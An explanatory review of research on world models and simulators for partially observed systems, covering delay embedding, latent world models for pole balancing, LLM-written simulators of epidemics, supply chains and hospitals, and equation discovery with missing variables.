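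The researchers trained linear models on simulations from 100 random starting conditions, with 2,000 frames from each. With varying conductivity, the heat model's error fell as the history grew to 16 frames, and extending it to 20 gave no further benefit. In a direct least-squares fit, the error dropped well before 16 frames. On the uniform heat equation, a model with a 16-frame history did much worse, which they attribute to the lack of observability.

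That explanation seems only half right. Lack of observability does prevent anyone from rebuilding the full grid, but it shouldn't hurt forecasts of the averages, which this model was producing. A ripple that averages to zero keeps its shape as it fades, so its average stays zero and it never affects a reading. In the simplest case, the identical blocks, the gap between them can't be worked out from their average, yet "20 again" is a perfect forecast. In any linear system like this, observable or not, each reading can be calculated from past readings by a fixed linear rule. For uniform heat and patches of 16 points, 16 past frames are enough for that rule. So a perfect linear model existed, but training didn't find it. The researchers call these fitting problems ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data can change the fitted weights a lot. That may be the real cause, although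 it also applies to the version that worked.

Hidden information spoils a forecast when it will affect later observations but has not yet affected any. For example, goods in transit spoil a forecast of a shop's stock if the shop keeps no record of its orders.

For longer rollouts, the full pipeline received 16 true frames and generated the next 100. Its error grew for the waves and shrank for the heat. The shrinking error is weak evidence of the model's skill, because heat evens out and any model that drifts toward a uniform temperature will end up close to the correct answer.

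Ross and colleagues also tried the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. On data scaled from −1 to 1, the average one-step error was as low as 0.0014. But in rollouts of 300 frames, the correlation between a point's earlier and later values matched the real system only over short time gaps. They checked observability numerically, and only in a one-dimensional version of the equation. For their last case, turbulent flow around a cylinder, nobody knows whether the system is observable. They treat the model's good results as evidence that it is, but this evidence is weak because readings can be predictable even when the underlying state can't be recovered from them.

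### What a history can guarantee

The main guarantee for nonlinear systems without randomness is a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981. It justifies delay embedding, which replaces the unknown state with a list of successive readings from one sensor. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions. If the state has d dimensions, 2d + 1 equally spaced readings from almost any smooth sensor are enough for different states to produce different lists, and the map between states and lists is smooth in both directions. Five readings are therefore enough for a damped pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed. The theorem excludes some cases, such as cycles that last a small whole number of sampling intervals.

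Some sensors are exceptions to "almost any", but a slight change is enough to fix them. The average of the two identical blocks is one such exception, and giving one block slightly more weight would make the system observable.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because the theorem preserves the topology of the states but not their geometry, as Yap and Eftekhari (2014) point out in *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding*. Two very different states can therefore produce nearly the same list of readings, so a little noise is enough to make them indistinguishable. People who use the method usually take more readings than the minimum. The spacing between readings also matters. According to *Stable Takens' Embedding Theorem for Non-Uniformly-Sampled Linear Systems* (2026), a single long delay can miss the fast part of a system with both fast and slow parts, and mixing short and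 long delays may work better.

The theorem also applies to only one fixed system, which matters more for unfamiliar regimes. When the dynamics change, so does the function that turns readings into a state. Suppose a model has learned the two blocks with a sensor on the first, and someone then presses them together more firmly, so that each moves a fifth of the way toward the other instead of a tenth. Readings of 0 and 4 now mean that the second block started at 20. The model still infers 40 and predicts a third reading of 7.2, but the true one is 6.4. As with the changed lead time, a longer history alone wouldn't fix this.

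Random transitions remove the guarantee. Suppose each block's temperature also rises or falls by a random amount every minute, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Readings of 0 and 4 then imply only that 0.1w plus a random amount equals 4. A disturbance of 1 degree in the first block has the same effect as a difference of 10 degrees in the second, so without other information the best estimate of w is 40, with a standard deviation of 10. More readings reduce the uncertainty, but it never disappears because new disturbances keep changing the second block's temperature.

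Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues report that earlier researchers extended the theorem to systems with finitely many possible random influences, which requires more readings, but that these extensions fail for randomness in general. Ohkubo (2026), in *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems*, proposes a different interpretation of the method. In a random system, a history generally determines a probability distribution over hidden or future states instead of a single state. This distribution is the belief state from the workshop example. Although each path is random, the distribution changes according to a deterministic equation, so a model can aim to predict its mean, spread and higher moments. Ohkubo presents part of the argument as a heuristic, because nonlinear systems generally need infinitely many moments and any practical model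 can use only finitely many.

### Balancing a pole from pixels

A single photograph of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed. A few photographs in a row show both, at least roughly, so a model that receives them should be able to infer the speed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether three well-known world models do so. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting reward, the score for the task. TD-MPC2 predicts reward without reconstructing observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent vector, without reconstruction or reward, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions.

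The tasks were Pendulum (swing a pendulum upright), CartPole (swing up and balance a pole hinged to a moving cart) and Reacher (touch a target with a two-jointed arm). All three are deterministic, with states of three to six numbers. For each model and task, the researchers trained four copies on images, using different random seeds, and four more on the true state. They tested every copy on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

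They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, encoding an observation and then predicting one step must give the same latent vector as letting the real system take that step and encoding the result. Second, different states must have different latent vectors, so that nothing about the state is lost. Without the second, the constant encoder in Zhu's example would count as faithful.

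Latent rollout consistency measures the first condition over many steps. The model predicts a latent vector H steps ahead from the recorded actions, and the researchers compare it with the vector that the encoder produces from the real observations up to that time:

consistency = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared distance from the average)

Both sums run over all the test episodes. If the true values in two episodes are 0 and 10 and the predictions are 1 and 9, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average of 5 add up to 50, so the consistency is 96%. Always predicting the average scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. For the second condition, the researchers trained small networks to decode positions and velocities from the latent vectors. They express each error as a percentage of the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers.

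TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards from images even though their rollouts were poor after only a few steps. Decoding errors were 0–7% for positions in most conditions but 3–22% for velocities. On CartPole, the decoded rollouts of all three image-based models diverged from the real path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. A controller can still perform well because it gets a new image at every step and may not need the rollout. The learned policy may also encode information about the dynamics that the explicit model lacks.

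The researchers then varied the information in the CartPole input. The table gives consistency at ten steps and the error in decoding velocity.

| Input | TD-MPC2, consistency | TD-MPC2, velocity error | LeWM, consistency | LeWM, velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 97.4% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Three images | 29.6% | 11.5% | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| Three images and true velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% | 99.6% | 1.3% |
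| One image | 27.7% | 130.6% | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 1.8% | 99.3% | 1.3% |

A single image doesn't show velocity, and the models decode it worse than the control does. Three images contain most of the velocity information, but TD-MPC2's rollouts hardly improve until the model also receives the exact values. Those values don't help DreamerV3, perhaps because the part that makes predictions never receives them directly.

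Low image resolution could explain some of the missing precision, but it is probably not the main cause, because LeWM's velocity error was about the same even though it received images 224 pixels wide instead of 64. If a 64-pixel row spans about three and a half meters of rail, each pixel covers more than 5 centimeters, while a cart moving at half a meter per second travels only 2 centimeters between the first image and the third.

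The LeWM columns also show that consistency can be a misleading measure. With one image, the model had no information about the velocities but still reached a consistency of 79.4%, because little changes in ten steps. With three images, it reached 96.7% but still failed the task, with a reward of 151 out of a possible 1,000.

In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with the five numbers that make up the true state, scrambled by a fixed, exactly reversible function. LeWM solved CartPole when the function had zero or one layers and failed when it had two or three. The input always contained all the information, so the failures must have come from LeWM's inability to extract it rather than from missing sensor data.

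TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 were tested on random actions, though they learned mostly from their own increasingly skilled behavior. This mismatch may lower their scores, but it can't explain a gap that appears only with images, because the versions trained on true states were tested the same way and reached 97.4% and 95.2% at ten steps on CartPole.

Tasks this simple can provide counterexamples that refute the idea that a model that controls a system well must also predict it well. These systems have no randomness, so chance can't explain the poor predictions. The tasks can't show how common the problem is in larger models or richer environments. The researchers say their results leave open what happens with random or discrete events, where there is no single correct rollout and consistency with one would be the wrong target.

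### Training on longer rollouts

Part of the same group soon showed that a different training method avoids much of the trouble. The model in *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) makes two main changes. It predicts the rate of change of the latent vector, like a neural ODE, and it trains on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of one, which penalizes errors that build up. It learns from three images at a time, without rewards, and has about 300,000 parameters, compared with 5 million for TD-MPC2 and 17 to 18 million for the other two. It has two versions, which differ in how they keep the latent vectors from collapsing to a constant. The contrastive version pushes the vectors of different observations apart, and the Gaussian version pushes the whole set toward a bell-shaped distribution.

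| Model, trained on images | Consistency at 1 second, average of three tasks | Reward, Pendulum | Reward, Reacher | Reward, CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| One-step baseline, Gaussian | 37.4% | 12 | 87 | 201 |
| One-step baseline, contrastive | 51.2% | 3 | 104 | 154 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
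| world2vec, contrastive | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The baselines are the fairest comparison because they used the same data and similar networks. Longer training rollouts account for much of the gain. In the Gaussian version, lengthening them from 1 step to 20 raised consistency from 59.3% to 90.2% on Pendulum and from 0% to 86.4% on CartPole.

So the images contained much more information than the earlier models had extracted. CartPole remains unsolved from images, however, and the decoding results suggest a reason. With 40-step training, the Gaussian version reached 88.9% consistency on this task, but its latent vectors accounted for only 38.9% of the variation in the true state, almost the same as the 38.4% with one-step training. Longer rollouts made the latent vectors predictable but did not restore the missing state information. The contrastive version's latent vectors accounted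 for 79.8% of the variation, but it still failed the task.

Schmidt and colleagues also gave the model scrambled position readings instead of images, so it had to infer velocities from three consecutive readings. It solved CartPole under both light and heavy scrambling, with rewards of about 850 and 700 respectively, while the baselines stayed between 200 and 300. The model can evidently infer velocities, so the likely obstacle with images is extracting positions from pixels.

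Predicting a rate of change also allowed a model to run at a frame rate it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained the model on Reacher at 10 images per second, then ran it at 50 by shortening the time step in its equation. A model that had learned to predict the next image directly would have had no time step to shorten. In the example they show, the reward was 903 at the old rate and 952 at the new one.

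Randomness had mixed effects in a further test on 71 simulated chaotic systems, in which the observations preserved the full state. When the researchers added more noise to the systems, the latent vectors matched the true state better, and the median share of variation explained rose from about 80% to 98%. The noise pushes a system in directions it would otherwise rarely take, so the data contain more information about it. However, the noise also made exact long-range prediction impossible.

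All these consistency scores come from episodes of random actions, and world2vec trained on random actions too. A planner may behave quite differently. When Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWM on their own Reacher data, its consistency was 95.2% at one second, yet its reward was 21 and it reached only 14.7% of goals 25 steps away. They attribute the gap to planning, which takes the model into states that are rare in the random recordings.

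## Epidemics, stock and hospital beds

The pendulums and carts followed fixed equations, so each state and action led to one next state. Epidemics, shops and hospitals are less predictable. They change in discrete steps, such as a person catching a disease or a bed becoming free, and the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes. Holt and colleagues used three systems of this kind to compare neural networks, methods that search for equations, and simulators written by a language model. Their method, G-Sim, had the lowest average error on all three, but this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions than they suggest.

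### Three random systems

The researchers wrote a simulator for each system and used its runs, typically 60 days long, as data. The epidemic divides about 1,000 people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Each day, every susceptible person becomes infected with probability

1 − e^(−βI/N)

where I is the number of infected people, N is the population and β is 0.5. Every infected person recovers with probability 0.1.

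The supply chain is a simplified version of the beer game with a single shop. Customers want 5 units a day on average, and orders take two days to arrive. The state includes the stock, the backlog and a list of shipments in transit, each with its remaining travel time.

The hospital has 5 intensive-care beds and 20 ordinary ones. Three diseases bring in an average of 1, 2 and 1.5 patients a day, who stay for about 5, 6 and 4 days. On average, patients need 5 + 12 + 6 = 23 of the 25 beds, and on busy days the hospital turns people away. A patient's daily risk of death rises with time in the hospital. The state lists every patient, with the disease, the type of bed and the days left until discharge.

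Holt and colleagues' study mainly tests how models handle chance and whole numbers, although they call the shop and the hospital partially observable. They argue that the retailer sees only the stock and the backlog, while shipments on the way remain uncertain, and that nobody at the hospital knows the future arrivals or how each patient's illness will develop. But future arrivals are random events rather than hidden facts about the present. The shop's recorded state includes the shipments on the way and their remaining travel times, and the hospital's includes the length of each patient's remaining stay, which a real manager might not know. The language model's instructions describe all these records.

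### How G-Sim builds a simulator

The language model, OpenAI's o1, receives a description of the system and an empty code template. It writes a function that advances the state by one day, and it lists the numbers in that function that need fitting, with a plausible range for each. Calibration then fits those numbers in one of two ways.

Evolutionary search starts with 200 candidate sets of parameter values. For ten generations, it runs the simulator with each set, favors the sets with the lowest squared error, and recombines and slightly alters them. Simulation-based inference draws 1,000 sets from the declared ranges, runs the simulator with each, and trains a neural network to infer from a run which values could have produced it. Given the real data, the network returns a probability distribution over the values, and G-Sim uses the mean of that distribution.

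G-Sim then diagnoses the simulator by measuring how far its outputs are from held-out data and calculating the error for each variable. The language model receives its earlier code, the fitted numbers and these errors, suggests improvements, and writes a new version. The loop runs for at most five rounds in most experiments, and G-Sim keeps the version with the best score.

In the epidemic logs, the language model's prior knowledge was enough to give its first draft the correct structure, with one number for infection and one for recovery. When asked to improve the draft, the model proposed that recovered people might catch the disease again. Calibration set the reinfection rate to −0.01, effectively zero, and the validation score worsened from 0.414 to 0.474. The loop kept the first draft, which was the correct choice because the real epidemic has no reinfection.

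### One-step scores

For the main comparison, the researchers started each model from states in held-out runs and drew many possible next states, then did the same with the true simulator. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of next states, averaged over the starting states. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

| Method | Epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
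|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 65.1 ± 2.21 | 38.3 ± 0.40 | 231 ± 0.14 |
| Genetic programming | 63.6 ± 7.64 | 30.7 ± 1.41 | 231 ± 0.04 |
| SINDy | 23.9 ± 0.40 | 18.2 ± 0.24 | 199 ± 0.04 |
| Recurrent network | 16.7 ± 1.61 | 9.71 ± 2.21 | 199 ± 2.49 |
| Transformer | 3.30 ± 0.15 | 2.29 ± 0.06 | 199 ± 0.25 |
| Language model's first draft | 1.17 ± 0.71 | 2.63 ± 2.79 | 102 ± 1.01 |
| First draft, calibrated | 0.469 ± 0.107 | 9.89 ± 15.3 | 103 ± 2.06 |
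| G-Sim, evolutionary search | 0.405 ± 0.060 | 1.55 ± 1.39 | 101 ± 17.4 |
| G-Sim, simulation-based inference | 0.351 ± 0.094 | 1.22 ± 1.68 | 5.24 ± 2.70 |

The test runs use the same simulators and settings as the training runs, and the models predict only one step ahead. The table therefore includes no out-of-distribution tests or multi-step rollouts.

On the supply chain, G-Sim's advantage over the transformer is uncertain. The interval for its better version runs from below zero, which is impossible for a distance, to 2.90, above the transformer's 2.29, so a few runs must have gone much worse than the others. Calibrating the first draft raised its average error from 2.63 to 9.89, again with a huge spread. On the epidemic, the code clearly beats the networks, but the calibrated first draft is about as good as the full loop.

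### Why one forecast fails on counts

All five baselines predict a single next state. They are trained to minimize an error, typically the squared error, which rewards predicting the average. When the scoring procedure draws a thousand possible next states from such a model, all thousand are identical.

An average of 4.5 patients arrive at the hospital each day, but the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent arrivals, and often differs from the average by two or more. The Wasserstein distance from any single-number prediction to this distribution is at least 1.68, so a model that predicts one number can score poorly even if it has learned the exact arrival rate.

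Capacity causes a more serious error. Suppose five beds are free. A deterministic model compares the average of 4.5 arrivals with the five beds and predicts that every patient is admitted. But more than five patients arrive on about 30% of days, so the hospital admits an average of 3.9 patients a day and turns away 0.6. The model overstates admissions by 16% and predicts no refusals, although the number of refusals is what a manager most needs to know. SINDy's library also contained only terms up to second order, and no formula built from those terms can reproduce the way admissions abruptly stop rising when the beds run out.

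Deaths are rare, so the average doesn't describe a typical day. If each of 20 patients has a 1.5% risk of dying on a given day, the expected number of deaths is 0.3, but on 74% of days nobody dies. Discharges are easier to predict here because the state includes each patient's remaining stay. Without that information, a model would have to treat discharges as random too.

Small outbreaks have the same problem over a longer period. With the study's rates, an outbreak that starts with one infected person dies out by chance about 16% of the time, and otherwise it usually spreads through most of the population. A smooth model with the same rates always predicts the large epidemic, and the average of the two outcomes doesn't match either one.

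This may explain most of the transformer's error on the epidemic. By a rough calculation, a model that predicted the exact average from the starting conditions in the test set would score about 2.8, if the distance covers all three groups together, compared with the transformer's 3.30. The transformer may have learned the average course of the disease quite well but had no way to represent chance. A network that outputs probabilities for each count would have been a fairer comparison, but the study didn't include one.

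The hospital scores of 199 and 231 need another explanation. The hospital has only 25 beds, so any forecast of occupied beds between 0 and 25 is off by at most 25. Most of each score presumably comes from the patient list, whose length changes daily, but Holt and colleagues don't explain how they turned the list into a fixed set of numbers for the networks or for the score. Five quite different methods also produced only two scores, with mostly tiny intervals, which looks more like a shared problem with the data format than five separate failures to learn how a hospital works.

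The study also doesn't say how many past states and actions the transformer and the recurrent network received, though both can use them. The networks didn't need any history if they received the complete lists of shipments and patients, but if they received only totals, the number of past orders in the input would matter a great deal, as it did for the shop with a four-week window.

The language model, by contrast, got a written explanation of every field. Its instructions also called the first system a COVID SIR environment and the second a single-stage Beer Game, which revealed much of the answer because both are textbook models described in many public documents. The hospital's instructions described its beds, diseases and patient records, and the order of events each day. This information is a legitimate advantage if the task is to simulate something people already understand, but success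 with it doesn't show that the method could work out an unfamiliar mechanism from data.

### Two calibrations, two answers

For the hospital, the choice of calibration changed G-Sim's score from 101 to 5.24. Holt and colleagues also checked which variables influence which others in G-Sim's simulators and report a perfect match with the real hospital. Evidently a simulator can have all the right connections and still score poorly, because the connections don't determine the rates or the formulas.

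Part of the trouble may lie in squared error. If a random simulator produces one value and the real system another, then

expected squared error = (difference between means)² + simulator variance + real variance

The search can therefore lower its error by making the simulator less random than reality. A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, so reducing the randomness also reduces the average number of arrivals. Suppose the true rate is 2 patients a day and the simulator's rate is r. The search minimizes (r − 2)² + r + 2, which is lowest at r = 1.5, 25% below the true rate. More data does not correct this.

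This applies if the search scores each random draw separately and averages the squared errors, as the description suggests. One calibrated simulator in the epidemic logs is consistent with this. Its infection rate is 0.449 and its daily chance of recovery is 8.1%, both below the true simulator's values of 0.5 (the default) and 10%. One example isn't enough to establish the cause.

The bias can't fully explain the score of 101, because the uncalibrated first draft scored 102. The two versions of G-Sim presumably also ended up with different code, so the better score may be partly due to a better draft. In a second experiment on the epidemic, which used the same code for both calibrations, the ranking from the main table reversed, with evolutionary search scoring 0.814 and simulation-based inference 1.29.

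### Precise numbers in the wrong structure

Simulation-based inference gives a range for each parameter, but the range is only as reliable as the structure of the code. It can be badly misleading, as the example of a ward with two kinds of patient shows.

Suppose half of a ward's patients stay exactly 2 days and half stay exactly 10, but the simulator gives every patient the same daily chance of leaving. The average stay is 6 days. Calibrating the simulator on 10,000 stays gives a daily chance of 1/6, give or take 0.0015. With that value, the simulator reproduces the average number of occupied beds, so checking only that average would not reveal that its distribution of stays is wrong.

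Suppose the hospital stops admitting patients. After ten days, the real ward is empty, but the simulator still has (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, of its patients. More data would only narrow the range around 1/6, which isn't any actual patient's daily chance of leaving. The mistake would be visible in a plot of individual stays, which would have bars only at 2 and 10 days.

Holt and colleagues note that severe structural errors often show up as very broad or oddly shaped distributions. The ward example shows that this warning sign can be missing. As one remedy, they suggest keeping several plausible structures and averaging over them.

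MechSim, described in *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026), goes some way in this direction. It starts with rival simulators instead of asking a language model to write one. Six are epidemic models, which differ in whether they include stages such as exposure, quarantine or vaccination, and four are supply-chain models, including the beer game. Each is calibrated by approximate Bayesian computation, which in its basic form draws parameter values at random, runs the simulator with them and keeps the values whose output is close to the data. Language-model agents then examine each simulator's assumptions, change them one at a time to measure their effect, and recommend a policy or a simulator.

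A separate, more detailed simulator supplies the true outcomes, so the candidates are likely to be wrong in some respect, as they would be in practice. If the calibrated candidates predict different outcomes for a lockdown, the spread shows uncertainty that a single calibration would miss. The method is less useful when every candidate lacks the same mechanism, because they can then all make similar, wrong predictions.

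### Lockdowns, late deliveries and extra beds

G-Sim's tests outside the training data are what-if experiments. To simulate lockdowns, the researchers multiplied the infection rate β in the true simulator and the matching number in G-Sim's code by the same factor, between 0.05 and 0.3, for the same days. Without a lockdown, each infected person initially infects about five others. The factors reduce that to between 0.25 and 1.5, so the strictest lockdowns shrink the outbreak and the mildest only slow it. G-Sim's plotted curves match the true simulator's well.

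But the researchers supplied the size of the effect, so the test confirms only that G-Sim's code has an infection rate in the right place and with roughly the right value, which the main table already implied. A government considering its first lockdown doesn't know how large the effect will be, and estimating that is usually the hard part of the forecast.

Holt and colleagues report no baseline scores on this test, arguing that the networks have no infection rate to multiply. A named, adjustable number is an advantage of code, but they could have trained a network on mild lockdowns, with lockdown strength as an input, and tested it on strict ones. That would have shown whether the code extrapolates better or is only easier to edit.

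The lead-time test has the same design. With lead times of 1 to 3 days, the shop has almost no backlog. At 4 to 6 days the backlog jumps, and G-Sim's jumps at about the same time and by a similar amount. With the default settings, the shop starts with about 20 units and nothing on order, and customers want 5 a day. The stock therefore lasts four days, and a backlog builds if the first delivery takes longer. Any simulator with the right demand and an adjustable delay would reproduce the jump.

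The shift is also easier than it looks, because every shipment in the state is stored with its remaining travel time and arrives when that reaches zero, whatever the original lead time was. Only the number attached to new orders has to change, and the researchers changed it by hand. A network given the same list of shipments might also have handled the change. The researchers again report no baseline scores, and no error figures for G-Sim. A later section on stress tests describes a lead-time test that would distinguish between the models.

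The third experiment used G-Sim to choose a policy. The options were 20 possible start dates for a 20-day lockdown and 20 possible numbers of extra beds, from none to 9,500. The cost was

overflow patients + 10 × extra beds + 20 × days of lockdown

The true simulator's best policy started on day 10 with 2,500 extra beds and cost 29,274. G-Sim's best policy started on day 15 with the same number of beds and cost 32,703, about 12% more. Holt and colleagues call this a close match.

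However, the beds and the lockdown account for 25,400 of each total. The rest is the number of patients without a bed, 3,874 under the best policy and 7,303 under G-Sim's. If both totals come from the true simulator, which the study doesn't make clear, the five-day delay nearly doubles that number. If G-Sim's total comes from its own simulator, the real penalty is unknown.

The experiment can't be about the 25-bed hospital in the main table either. That hospital has no use for thousands of beds, and its patients don't infect anyone, so a lockdown would do nothing. The experiment must have used a different system, probably an epidemic with a limit on beds, so its results don't show that the simulator with a score of 5.24 supports good decisions.

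### An earlier test with scores for every model

HDTwinGen, an older system from the same laboratory, was given a more informative shift test. In *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems*, Holt, Liu and van der Schaar (2024) had GPT-4 write hybrid models, in which a small neural network can correct the equations. HDTwinGen wrote, fitted and revised models in much the same cycle as G-Sim, but handled only smooth, continuous systems.

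In the shift test, the models predicted the size of lung tumors under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Training patients started with tumors of up to 574 cubic centimeters, and test patients with tumors of 804 to 1,149. The researchers verified that the two ranges never overlapped during the runs. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Method | Familiar tumor sizes | Larger tumors |
|---|---|---|
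| Neural ODE | 0.0115 | 1.75 |
| SINDy | 0.302 | 5.9 |
| Recurrent network | 14,300 | 184,000 |
| Transformer | 0.0262 | 11,900 |
| HDTwinGen | 0.00872 | 0.0846 |

Here the familiar score gives little warning. The transformer is nearly as good as the neural ODE on familiar sizes, but its error grows about 450,000-fold on larger tumors, against 150-fold for the neural ODE and tenfold for HDTwinGen. (The study's text names the neural ODE as the method with the largest relative increase, which its own table contradicts.)

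The likely reason is that the neural ODE predicts a rate of change and adds it to the current size, so even a poor estimate starts from the correct size. The transformer predicts the next size directly and was never trained to output a number above its training range. To keep the training and test ranges apart, the researchers ran the simulator in hourly instead of daily steps. Tumors change little in an hour, so repeating the last size would probably have beaten the transformer by a wide margin.

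The change of time step could also have distorted the comparison, because a network trained on daily steps would predict a day's growth for every hour. The description isn't explicit about whether training used hourly steps too, but the errors on familiar sizes are far below those in the study's main experiment, which suggests that it did.

HDTwinGen also had an advantage because its instructions included the title of the published tumor model that generated the data. Another test used an epidemic from a simulator of individual people, which no short set of equations describes exactly. On familiar conditions, the transformer had a lower average error there than HDTwinGen (0.309 against 1.72), though the intervals overlap.

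Holt and colleagues also tested a lockdown. Unlike in the later G-Sim experiment, they described it to the language model in words and let the model choose the new infection rate. The true rate fell by about 75%, and the model lowered its own by about 70%. How impressive that is depends on the wording of the description, which the study doesn't give. The neural ODE and SINDy predicted that the epidemic would continue as before, because their input contained no information about the lockdown.

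### Testing the change in question

A good fit to past data can hide a fault that matters only when something changes. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, found an example in a loan application simulator written by a language model. In the records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. The program ignored the recorded durations and always used one day, and it reproduced every past outcome. When the researchers asked what would happen if one applicant finished in one second, the program still added a full day.

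They then tested many such programs with questions whose answers they could calculate independently. Programs written by two recent Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4% of the total. Of these, 207 came from programs that had reproduced the relevant history exactly, and nearly all of those 207 were on one of the three platforms tested.

The proposed remedy, Vouch, tests the kind of change that a question is about. If the question is about one applicant's duration, Vouch changes another applicant's duration and checks that the second applicant's outcome changes and that nothing earlier does. The same idea would work in a hospital simulator. For example, adding three days to one patient's stay should affect the beds from the original discharge date onward, but not before.

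Vouch let through only 5 wrong answers while accepting 80.1% of all question-and-program pairs. On the platform with most of the errors, it also rejected 123 of the 2,052 correct answers that had passed the history check. An accepted answer can still be wrong, because a program can respond to a change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. When the researchers added a worker to the process, every program failed the history check and Vouch accepted nothing. This avoids wrong answers, but it gives no help to a manager who wants to know what an extra worker would do.

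The simulator in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) replays recorded outside events instead of simulating them, and learns only how the system responds. For a hospital, this would mean running last winter's actual arrivals through a simulated ward with ten more beds. This works if the arrivals would have been the same with the extra beds and if the records include the patients the hospital turned away. An epidemic doesn't meet the first condition, because a lockdown changes who gets infected and therefore who arrives.

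Real epidemics are also much harder to observe than the one in G-Sim's tests, where the models receive the exact number of infected people every day. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) treats the true number of infections as hidden. Health authorities have only test results, hospital admissions and deaths, which lag behind infections by days or weeks and are later corrected. Surveys can be badly wrong. In a Kenyan study the paper cites, 12% of people said they didn't wear masks, but observers found that about 90% didn't.

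The policy can also change the measurements. Suppose 1,000 people are infected and tests find 20% of them, giving 200 reported cases. A lockdown then reduces infections to 800, but testing increases at the same time and finds 30% of them, so reported cases rise to 240. A model that receives only case numbers would learn that lockdowns spread the disease, and it might still forecast next week's cases accurately as long as lockdowns and extra testing came together. Memon and colleagues would model infections and their measurement separately, with the policy as an input to both. Case numbers alone can't show how much of a change comes from infections and how much from measurement, so the model would also need other data, such as the number of tests or results from random sampling of the population.

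## Equation discovery with missing variables

The language model in G-Sim had already learned how epidemics and supply chains work. Equation-discovery methods start with only recordings and a list of terms that the law might contain, and they search for a formula that fits the recordings. These methods are appealing because a true law also holds outside the training data. But they can find it only if the recordings include the right variables and the list includes the right terms.

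### How SINDy finds a formula

Consider a weight that moves on a spring without friction. In suitable units, its position x and velocity v follow

x' = v

v' = −x

where the prime marks a rate of change. If the weight starts at rest at x = 1, then x = cos t and v = −sin t.

SINDy first estimates the rates of change from differences between readings. With readings every 0.1 time units, x is 0.622 at t = 0.9 and 0.454 at t = 1.1, so its rate of change at t = 1 is about (0.454 − 0.622)/0.2 = −0.84. SINDy then evaluates every term in its library at every reading. For a library of 1, x and v, the values at t = 1 are 1, 0.54 and −0.84. Finally, it looks for a small set of coefficients that satisfies

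rates of change = library values × coefficients

A common way to do this is thresholded least squares. An ordinary least-squares fit gives every term a coefficient, and the method sets coefficients with magnitudes below a chosen threshold to zero. It then refits the remaining terms and repeats until no more terms drop out. For the weight, it gives x' = 0.998v and v' = −0.998x. The small error comes from the gaps between readings.

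### When nobody records the velocity

Suppose a sensor records only x. The weight passes x = 0.5 moving right at a speed of 0.87, and later passes it again moving left at the same speed. No formula for x' in terms of x alone can give both velocities. Over whole cycles the velocities cancel, so least squares returns x' = 0, which would mean the weight never moves.

A law for x does exist, but it is second-order. Since x' = v, the rate of change of x' is −x, or

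x'' = −x

The same law can be written with past readings instead of derivatives. With readings 0.1 apart, the next x is 1.99 times the present x, minus the previous x. Two readings are enough because the system is observable through x.

In nonlinear systems, losing a variable can also make the library wrong. In a simple model of x rabbits and y foxes,

x' = x − xy

y' = xy − y

and a library of x, y and xy covers everything. If nobody counts the foxes, eliminating y gives

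x'' = (x')²/x − (x − x')(x − 1)

The first term divides by x, so no library made only of products of x and x' contains it. For the spring, adding one more derivative was enough, but here the modeler would also have to think of adding a fraction to the library.

### Noise and jumps

Recovering a missing variable from derivatives requires clean data. Suppose each reading of x has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, and readings are 0.01 time units apart. The errors in the estimated velocity and acceleration then have standard deviations of 0.7 and 245, although the true values never exceed 1. Taking readings 0.5 apart would cut the acceleration error to about 0.1, but it would understate the acceleration by 2% because the readings would miss some of the curve's bend. *Learning Hidden Ecological and Epidemic Processes in a Reduced-Order Space* (Vasilyeva, Wei and colleagues, 2026)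 notes that modelers may smooth noisy data before running SINDy to reduce such errors.

Whole-number data cause a similar problem even without measurement error. If a shop sells 4 cases a day at random times and records its stock every hundredth of a day, the estimated rate of change is zero in 96% of the intervals and usually −100 in the rest. Over 100 days, the estimates average about −4, give or take 0.2, however often the shop takes readings. A regression can find that average, but the resulting equation describes stock that falls smoothly, without randomness. The three systems on which SINDy scored poorly against G-Sim all consist of such counts.

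*MDBench* (Ziaei Bideh, Georgievska and Gryak, 2026) tested 12 discovery methods on 63 ordinary differential equations, which describe change over time, and 14 partial differential equations, which also describe variation across space. It added 1% to 32% noise to the readings. Even 1% noise increased error far more for the partial differential equations, where methods must also estimate derivatives across space. The logarithm of the increase in error averaged 3.13 for these equations, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary ones.

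Genetic programming was the most accurate on the ordinary equations when noise was low. With more noise, it produced long, inaccurate formulas. SINDy's formulas stayed short, but because it discards weak terms, it can also discard real ones.

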